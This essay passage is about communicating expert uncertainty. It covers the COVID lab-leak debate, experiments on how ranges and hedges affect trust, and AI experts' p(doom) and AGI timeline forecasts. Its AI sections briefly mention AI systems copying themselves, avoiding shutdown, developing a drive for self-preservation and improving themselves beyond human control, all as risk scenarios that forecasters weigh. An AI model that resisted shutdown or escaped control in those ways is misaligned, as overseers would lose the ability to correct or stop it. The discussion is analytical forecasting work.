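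Others answer that stating the odds would have made a bad year worse, and they can cite the same letter. Scientific American's *Divisive COVID 'Lab Leak' Debate Prompts Dire Warnings from Researchers* reports that some aggressive proponents of a laboratory leak treated the letter as support for their own ideas. One of them also posted sexual insults about Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who had been explaining the evidence for a natural origin. Relman recalled a caller telling him that a scientist was receiving death threats because of his "rabble-rousing".

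The political setting was no calmer in 2020. That April, President Trump ordered NIH to cancel a $3.7 million grant to EcoHealth Alliance, citing what he said was evidence of a link to the Wuhan laboratory. A 30% estimate from Andersen, lead author of the best-known paper against a laboratory origin, would have been very useful to him. It might also have made China less cooperative. Andersen warned in 2021 that hostile demands for an investigation could make Chinese scientists less willing to share information, and Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan institute's coronavirus work, called the letter's request for the institute's records "definitely not acceptable".

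Nobody can observe what would have happened, and Relman's experience is an imperfect guide because he gave no odds and had not written the paper he was questioning. The 2021 uproar was also partly a reaction to the earlier dismissals. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that news organisations were having to update old articles that had called the lab leak a conspiracy theory.

China would probably have withheld its records either way, so the origin would probably still be unsettled. A reasonable guess is that the authors would have faced more abuse in 2020 and less in 2023 and 2026.

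### Clipped numbers

The main objection to candour is that people can misuse a number the day it is published, whereas a number kept private may never come out. "Leading virologist sees 30% chance of lab origin" would have been an accurate headline in June 2020, but readers would not have learned from it that the evidence was poor or that the estimate did not concern a weapon.

Careful wording offers limited protection against being misrepresented. In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton said on Fox News that there was no evidence the disease had come from the Wuhan laboratory, but that someone should ask whether it had. He called biological warfare "very unlikely". GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco* recounts that conspiracy theorists almost immediately turned his question into a claim about a Chinese bioweapon, and that many scientists and journalists then treated Cotton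 as if he had made that claim himself.

To include this in the model, suppose L is five times g, and a candid expert would lose as much trust from clipped quotations as she would have gained by hiding her doubt successfully. Compared with candour, hiding the doubt now gains her 2g if it works and loses her only 4g if it fails, so the break-even chance of exposure rises from one in six to one in three. An expert who cares only about her own reputation may do better to keep quiet when misuse is very likely and exposure is not.

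Defenders of candour reply that a number cannot be exposed as a secret if it has already been published. *Slack messages released by Rand Paul*, a Fox News report (Casiano, 2026), described authors who had "privately assigned up to 30% probability" to a laboratory leak while ruling it out in public. On its own, 30% is an ordinary expert estimate. The 2024 survey of specialists produced an average not far below it, and the organisers published that figure themselves.

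This reply addresses only accusations of concealment, not other kinds of misuse. Relman accepted that he could not stop people from misrepresenting him. But an expert who is quoted selectively can point to the full statement and its date, which is much easier than explaining why private messages that have been revealed differ from public statements.

The published number also has to be the expert's actual estimate, and it has to stay up to date. If Andersen had announced 90 to 10 in March 2020 and said nothing when he moved to 70 to 30 in June, Paul could have made almost the same accusation. An expert who gives odds therefore has a duty to revise them publicly, even though some people will treat each revision as an admission of guilt.

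## Experiments on what admitted uncertainty does to trust

Whether admitting doubt helps experts keep people's trust depends on how much trust they lose by admitting it, and how much more they lose later if they hid it and turned out to be wrong. Psychologists have measured both losses, mostly in online experiments where people read a short text and rate how much they trust it.

The better experiments measure trust in a claim separately from trust in its source. If a statistician says her figure is rough, readers should rely on the figure a little less, but they have no good reason to trust her less.

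### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of how to word uncertainty. It includes four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and read that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

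The table pools the four online experiments. As in the earlier table on climate messages, the percentages convert Cohen's d into a share of people. Here it is the share who would report less trust than the average reader who saw the number without its uncertainty.

| Added to the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | d = −0.15 (56%) | d = −0.03 (51%) |
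| Statement that the figure is uncertain | d = −0.55 (71%) | d = −0.21 (58%) |

The vague statement reduced trust much more than the range did, but it also gave readers less information. The range puts the unemployment figure within about 5% of the truth, whereas "somewhat" could mean 5% or 50%. So some of the lost trust in the figure is reasonable, but the lost trust in the source is harder to justify.

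Ranges may do little damage to trust partly because readers don't take them in. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not find the figure noticeably more or less uncertain. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it did not make readers think the figure was any less certain either. Few readers will therefore notice the doubt an expert admits by writing "an estimated 30%."

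The BBC experiment was the most realistic. On 15 October 2019, 1,531 readers of a live news story saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. One version gave the 3.9% figure with a range, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Its readers found the figure less certain (d = 0.19) but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Unemployment is a fairly uncontroversial subject, though, and these readers already thought well of the statisticians. The fourth online experiment used migration figures, which are far more contentious, and again the range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the civil servants behind it.

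Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test in 12 countries in the first months of the pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no reliable effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the people who produced it by 0.12 points.

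A second experiment, on 2,309 people in the UK, compared the current number of daily deaths with a forecast for the following week of 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. This wide range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters. The result is encouraging for people who publish forecasts, but readers could check this one within a week, and few AI researchers would give a p(doom) that anyone can check so soon.

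Other experiments found that admitting uncertainty can lower trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an American experiment by Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States that tested ways to present a study on whether glasses protect against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language version lowered trust in the information in Norway, while the American drop was smaller and could be due to chance. People shown the uncertainty were also less inclined to wear glasses, which is a sensible response to weak evidence but a drawback for an official who wants everyone to wear them.

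A range expresses doubt about a number, but experts may also need to say that the evidence behind the number is poor. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes three experiments on 6,489 people, some of whom saw a label rating the quality of the evidence. These participants reacted more strongly to a "low quality" label than to a "high quality" one. If Kristian Andersen had published his 70% estimate for a natural origin in June 2020 and added that the evidence was poor, readers would probably have trusted the estimate less, and they would have been right to, because the evidence was poor.

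### The average across studies

The newest meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. The seven studies without major design flaws also showed no overall effect.

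One of those flaws concerns the control group, who read a message without the admission of doubt. In some studies their message expressed certainty, and in others it just didn't mention uncertainty. An admission of doubt might compare more favorably with "the vaccine is definitely safe" than with "the vaccine is safe." Researchers also disagree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies.

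An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe older studies in which a range made the government seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of people, but dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%. A communicator who cares about average trust can accept that, but 8% to 20% of people is a large enough audience for someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory.

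### When the evidence changes

Three experiments on COVID-19 vaccines tested what happens when a claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and admitted that there might be unknowns. All participants then imagined learning a week later that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

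Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally (d = 0.01). Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it was lower among those who had read the confident version (d = 0.34). Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. People were more forgiving of the candid representative, who had been wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%.

However, the two announcements differed in more than their candour. The confident representative promised that the vaccine would cut infections and end restrictions, while the candid one only hoped it would. Some of the lost trust may therefore be due to the broken promise.

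Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, avoided this problem. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 British adults the same figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a confidence interval (a range that reflects the limits of the data). The interval did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then saw new figures, worse than the original estimate but just inside the interval. People who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. The study measured belief in the vaccine, not trust in whoever announced it, so it supports only part of what Batteux and colleagues found.

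In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a statement from a fictitious health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then told them that new data had shown a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty in its original statement. Some participants had also read a reason for the uncertainty, such as the small number of people vaccinated so far, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). Giving a reason did not appear to do any harm.

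Admitting uncertainty protected trust somewhat, whether later evidence fell inside the stated range, fell outside it, or contradicted the claim altogether. Research on other subjects is less consistent. Batteux and colleagues cite studies in which people were kinder to intelligence and financial forecasters who had admitted uncertainty, but also one on geological forecasts that found no difference.

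These results give rough values for the model of concealment in the previous section, where g is the trust an expert gains by successfully hiding a doubt and L is the trust she loses if exposed. Suppose L is 0.34, as in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues. If she could have stated her doubt as a numerical range, which lowers trust by 0.03, she is better off hiding it only when the chance of exposure is below about 8%. If the alternative was a vague hedge, which lowers trust by 0.21, that threshold rises to about 38%. These figures combine different experiments and should not be taken literally, but they suggest that whether an expert is better off admitting a doubt can depend on how she words it.

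The true L is probably larger than 0.34, because most people find it easier to forgive a mistake than a concealment. The imaginary representative was only mistaken, while Andersen's critics had private messages showing that he had known better.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. This fits the experiments, but people don't always know why they believe things, and someone who already disliked vaccines might well blame scientists and politicians for it.

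### When someone attacks the uncertainty

Most of these experiments use one short message and leave out the selective quotation that can happen on television. Most also invent the communicator, as Dries and colleagues point out in their 2026 meta-analysis, so participants have no history with the person and no party loyalty at stake. The experiments usually measure trust within minutes, whereas the virologists' critics had six years and a Senate committee to make their case. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for researchers to study longer-term reactions as well.

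*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. The experiments concerned the models used to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and they included criticism of the models from politicians. According to a Cornell University release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, disparaging the models reduced support for using them to guide reopening by 13%, and support for science in general also fell.

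Republican attacks on the models had little effect, and Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, reports that they even increased support for science among Democrats. The researchers think people expected Republicans to criticise the models and discounted their criticism, whereas Cuomo's surprised them.

If the same is true of the origins dispute, Senator Rand Paul's accusations would change fewer minds than doubts from scientists whom nobody suspects of sharing his politics. This fits David Relman's recollection that Democrats in Congress began to take a laboratory origin seriously after he and other scientists wrote to *Science* in 2021.

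Kreps and Kriner also found that, in the short term, alarming messages that played down the uncertainty raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. But trust in science could fall when the projections later changed. An official who needs people to stay at home this week might accept that risk, but a scientist who hopes to advise on the next pandemic probably shouldn't.

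Other experiments put real scientific findings beside misleading challenges. In their 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice describe two studies in which portraying vaccine safety as uncertain made people doubt it and see more disagreement among scientists. In the later study, which had 371 participants, the effect on attitudes was larger among people who already opposed vaccines. Koehler's experiment on economists, described earlier, showed that printing the number of experts on each side does not fully correct false balance. But Clarke and colleagues (2015) found that a statement about the true weight of evidence on vaccines and autism made people think scientists were more certain. Explaining why one side has the better evidence may work better than reporting how many experts are on each side.

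Warning people in advance can also help. Cook and colleagues (2017), with 714 participants, and van der Linden and colleagues (2017), with 2,167, tested attacks on the scientific consensus about climate change. According to Gustafson and Rice, the attacks in both studies made people think scientists agreed less, and a warning beforehand could remove that effect.

Those warnings were accurate because climate scientists do agree. If virologists had warned the public in 2020 that the debate over a laboratory accident was fake, the warning would have been misinformation. An honest warning would have been narrower. For example, Andersen could have written that his 30% covered accidents with unaltered viruses, and that anyone who cited it as evidence of a bioweapon was misusing it. The climate experiments make it plausible that such a warning would help, but they did not test one that accompanied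 real expert doubt.

The experiment on origin messages from the first year of the pandemic does not fill this gap either. It showed that people's beliefs depended heavily on which origin they read about, but it did not test whether they would trust a virologist who admitted to being unsure.

### What readers already believe

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence supports what people already think. For example, a reader who is sure that the virus came from an animal may be annoyed by a virologist who says it "probably" did. As the title states, they concluded that the effect does depend on whether the evidence fits people's beliefs.

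This seems to contradict van der Bles and colleagues, who found that people for and against immigration reacted in the same way to uncertain migration figures. But they asked people whether they liked immigration, not whether the figure matched their expectations. Someone hostile to immigration might think net migration of 101,000 from the EU is shockingly high or an obvious undercount, and would have a different reason in each case to welcome a range.

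People's ideas about science also affect how they react to uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice cite an experiment in which people who saw science as a continuing debate reacted better to uncertain climate research than people who expected it to deliver absolute truths. They also mention a study in which uncertainty about dioxin in sewage sludge lowered credibility, while uncertainty about reintroducing grey wolves raised it. Results from one topic may therefore not carry over to another, and human extinction is quite different from wolf reintroduction or unemployment.

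### Disagreement among experts

The uncertainty discussed so far has mostly come from a single source, but the more relevant case for AI is a public that can see experts contradicting one another. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments on 38,947 people and found that most of the harmful effects of uncertainty came from such disagreement, which they call consensus uncertainty. Seventeen of the 48 publications reported such harm, and by their count none reported a benefit from consensus uncertainty. Ranges and probabilities, which they class as technical uncertainty, had either positive effects or no effect.

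They suggest three reasons. People seem to prefer ambiguity to conflict, so they would rather hear ten engineers agree that a dam's risk is unclear than hear five contradict the other five. Readers may also roughly average expert opinions, in which case any dissent moves that average away from the main claim. Finally, dissent is evidence that the claim could be false, while a margin of error only makes it less exact.

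The contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than it looks. Gustafson and Rice put the vague hedges that van der Bles and colleagues tested in a separate category for gaps in knowledge. This leaves the technical category with numbers, which readers tolerate best. Even in the technical category, they list a 1995 study in which giving a range made people trust an agency more but rate its expertise lower.

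The harm from disagreement is also milder than "negative effects" suggests. In Gustafson and Rice's summary of the 17 publications, only four found lower credibility. Seven found only that people felt less certain or thought scientists were less certain, which is the right conclusion when scientists actually disagree.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found only small effects in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which covers 43 articles. Disagreement among experts had no reliable effect on credibility and slightly worsened attitudes to the message (d = −0.12). Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). Technical uncertainty slightly worsened attitudes (d = −0.15), but that figure is based on three studies, and Guo and colleagues count some vague hedges as technical uncertainty.

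The effect of disagreement varies with the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some harm when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. A plausible explanation is that Americans had already taken sides on climate change and could cite the dissenters to support their position.

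The effect also varies with the audience. Nan and Daily (2015) found that reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more favourable to them and opponents less so. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied the share of experts who agreed about an environmental policy, for example 60%, 80% or 98%. More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion.

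*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports that people trusted a disagreeing scientist less if the scientist had a conflict of interest (d = 0.40), and much less if the scientist's expertise was in an unrelated field (d = 0.93). People with better scientific reasoning were more sensitive to both. So it helps if journalists report dissenters' fields of expertise and any conflicts of interest.

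In the experiments, an expert who gives a range loses little or no trust at first and keeps more of it if the evidence changes. Visible disagreement does make a message somewhat less convincing, even when readers go on trusting the scientists, which gives some support to people who want experts to lead with what they agree on. For AI researchers, this suggests that arguing in public about p(doom) is more likely to weaken support for action than to ruin their reputations, at least until someone sets out to exploit the disagreement.

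A panel split between 1% and 9% would hide its disagreement if it reported the risk as "between 1% and 9%". The wording is tempting because readers would probably take the range as an ordinary margin of error, which they tolerate well. But they would then picture ten experts who are all unsure, when five are fairly confident that the other five are wrong.

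## How far AI experts disagree about catastrophe and timelines

AI experts disagree much more than the dam engineers, the most worried of whom put the risk at nine times their colleagues' figure. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys of larger groups give figures in between, which depend heavily on who answers and what outcome the question describes.

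### Estimates of catastrophe

Many of the figures still quoted come from two older surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events) debated the main threats to humanity before giving final estimates. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI has advanced so much since then that both surveys are now mainly of historical interest.

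The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's latest odds of catastrophe, given between 19 May and 10 June 2026. All the figures in the table are medians.

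| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers with recent publications | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
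| 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 12% and the chance of it nearly wiping humanity out at 3%. A journalist could accurately report either figure as their estimate of the risk of "AI catastrophe".

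Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question in the table. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

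Each LEAP figure is conditional on a particular scenario, so neither is a p(doom). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two people who accept both medians can still disagree about the overall risk. Someone who thinks the slow scenario is 60% likely and the rapid one 40% likely would put it at about 5%, while someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 10%.

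Experts and superforecasters agree more closely about smaller disasters. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. So the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction do not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

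In September 2026 several researchers at leading AI companies publicly estimated the risks from AI. One at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He gave no number, so his view is hard to compare with the other two estimates. All three chose to speak publicly, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

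The policies researchers favour are a separate matter from the odds they give for catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view with a p(doom) of 2%, or with none at all if her main worry was unemployment.

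### Summaries that are true and misleading

Suppose ten experts give p(doom) estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 18%. Both figures are correct, so someone can make the risk look smaller or larger by choosing which one to quote. They could also report only that four of the ten experts put the risk at 10% or more, or only that four put it at 2% or less.

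The mean depends heavily on a few people. If the expert who said 90% had not responded, the mean would have been about 10% and the median still 5%. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical expert thinks. But a government that trusted all ten experts equally and wanted a single probability for weighing costs against benefits should use the mean, because it gives every estimate equal weight, including the 90%. Neither figure shows the 900-fold disagreement among the experts.

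Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the January 2024 headlines about the 2023 survey were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. The headline figure also left out that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Grace, who led the survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of its methods have made people underrate it.

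Reporting on the 2022 tournament was also selective. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. But that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters gave about an eighth of that.

Even the organisers of a survey can misreport its results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an early LEAP question, in which panellists predicted how members of the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress. The institute had presented their answers as the probability of each pace. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for "rapid" while thinking its probability was close to zero.

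### Why they disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and think it would develop a drive to preserve itself.

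Experts disagree less about how to respond. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Field suspects that ignorance explains part of the disagreement, because the least worried experts also knew least about AI safety. His best-known example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of it. But in his detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it and knew no more. The other 37% knew at least a little, so the 21% figure cannot be right as worded.

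Most respondents knew little about the concept, but that may not be why they were unworried. People who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of lacking relevant knowledge. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field.

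If the two sides disagreed mainly out of ignorance, long discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

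Both groups' estimates barely changed during the discussion. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's figure about 167 times the sceptics'. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to a development outside the discussion: AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

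The two groups agreed on more than those medians suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 40% and 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years. They differed mainly over speed. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

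These differences came from two starting points that neither side could prove. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative crux was whether the participants' peers would change their minds. Experts can reasonably consider their peers' views, but this means that ten experts who all say 20% may have made far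 fewer than ten separate judgements.

Experts also disagree about how to interpret existing evidence. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research, partly because people draw very different conclusions from the same measurements.

Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

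### Timelines and their revisions

People who argue about AI timelines are often predicting different events, which could be years apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes half a dozen of these events, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.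 Assuming that agreement, the median forecast for its date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

Summarizing this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects things to move far faster and has revised its dates repeatedly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself during 2027. That year was the group's mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the central estimate. A year can be the most likely one with only a 20% chance. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by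 publication, and his colleagues' medians were later. The group added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to explain this.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Runaway self-improvement: likeliest year 2027, Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
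| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the authors say probably in 2027 |

The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep using even if it had to lay off its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. The second is harder to build, so the change between August and November was large.

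In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April revision, which relied on METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

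In a rough calculation, defensible changes to these two judgements bring the forecast forward by nearly two years. The calculation assumes a starting horizon of three hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. Reaching three years of work takes about 11 doublings, or five years at the old rate. Reaching one year of work takes about 9.4 doublings, or just over three years at the new rate. The group's own model also allows the doubling to speed up, which brings its dates forward further. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how far the trend will accelerate.

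New evidence prompted the November revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

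They checked the result with several simple extrapolations, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Much of this rests on estimates of progress inside one company, so using several methods adds less support than it would if they were independent. The group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

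Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration all along.

The best way to check whether a group that moves its dates this often is guessing is to score its earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. But they were grading their own predictions, and their group also produced the later estimate of 70–90% that Todd (2026) cites in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd's own comparison shows revenue running ahead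 of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formally validating the result could take several years.

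Todd says he was among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were more accurate about the economy, correctly predicting that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

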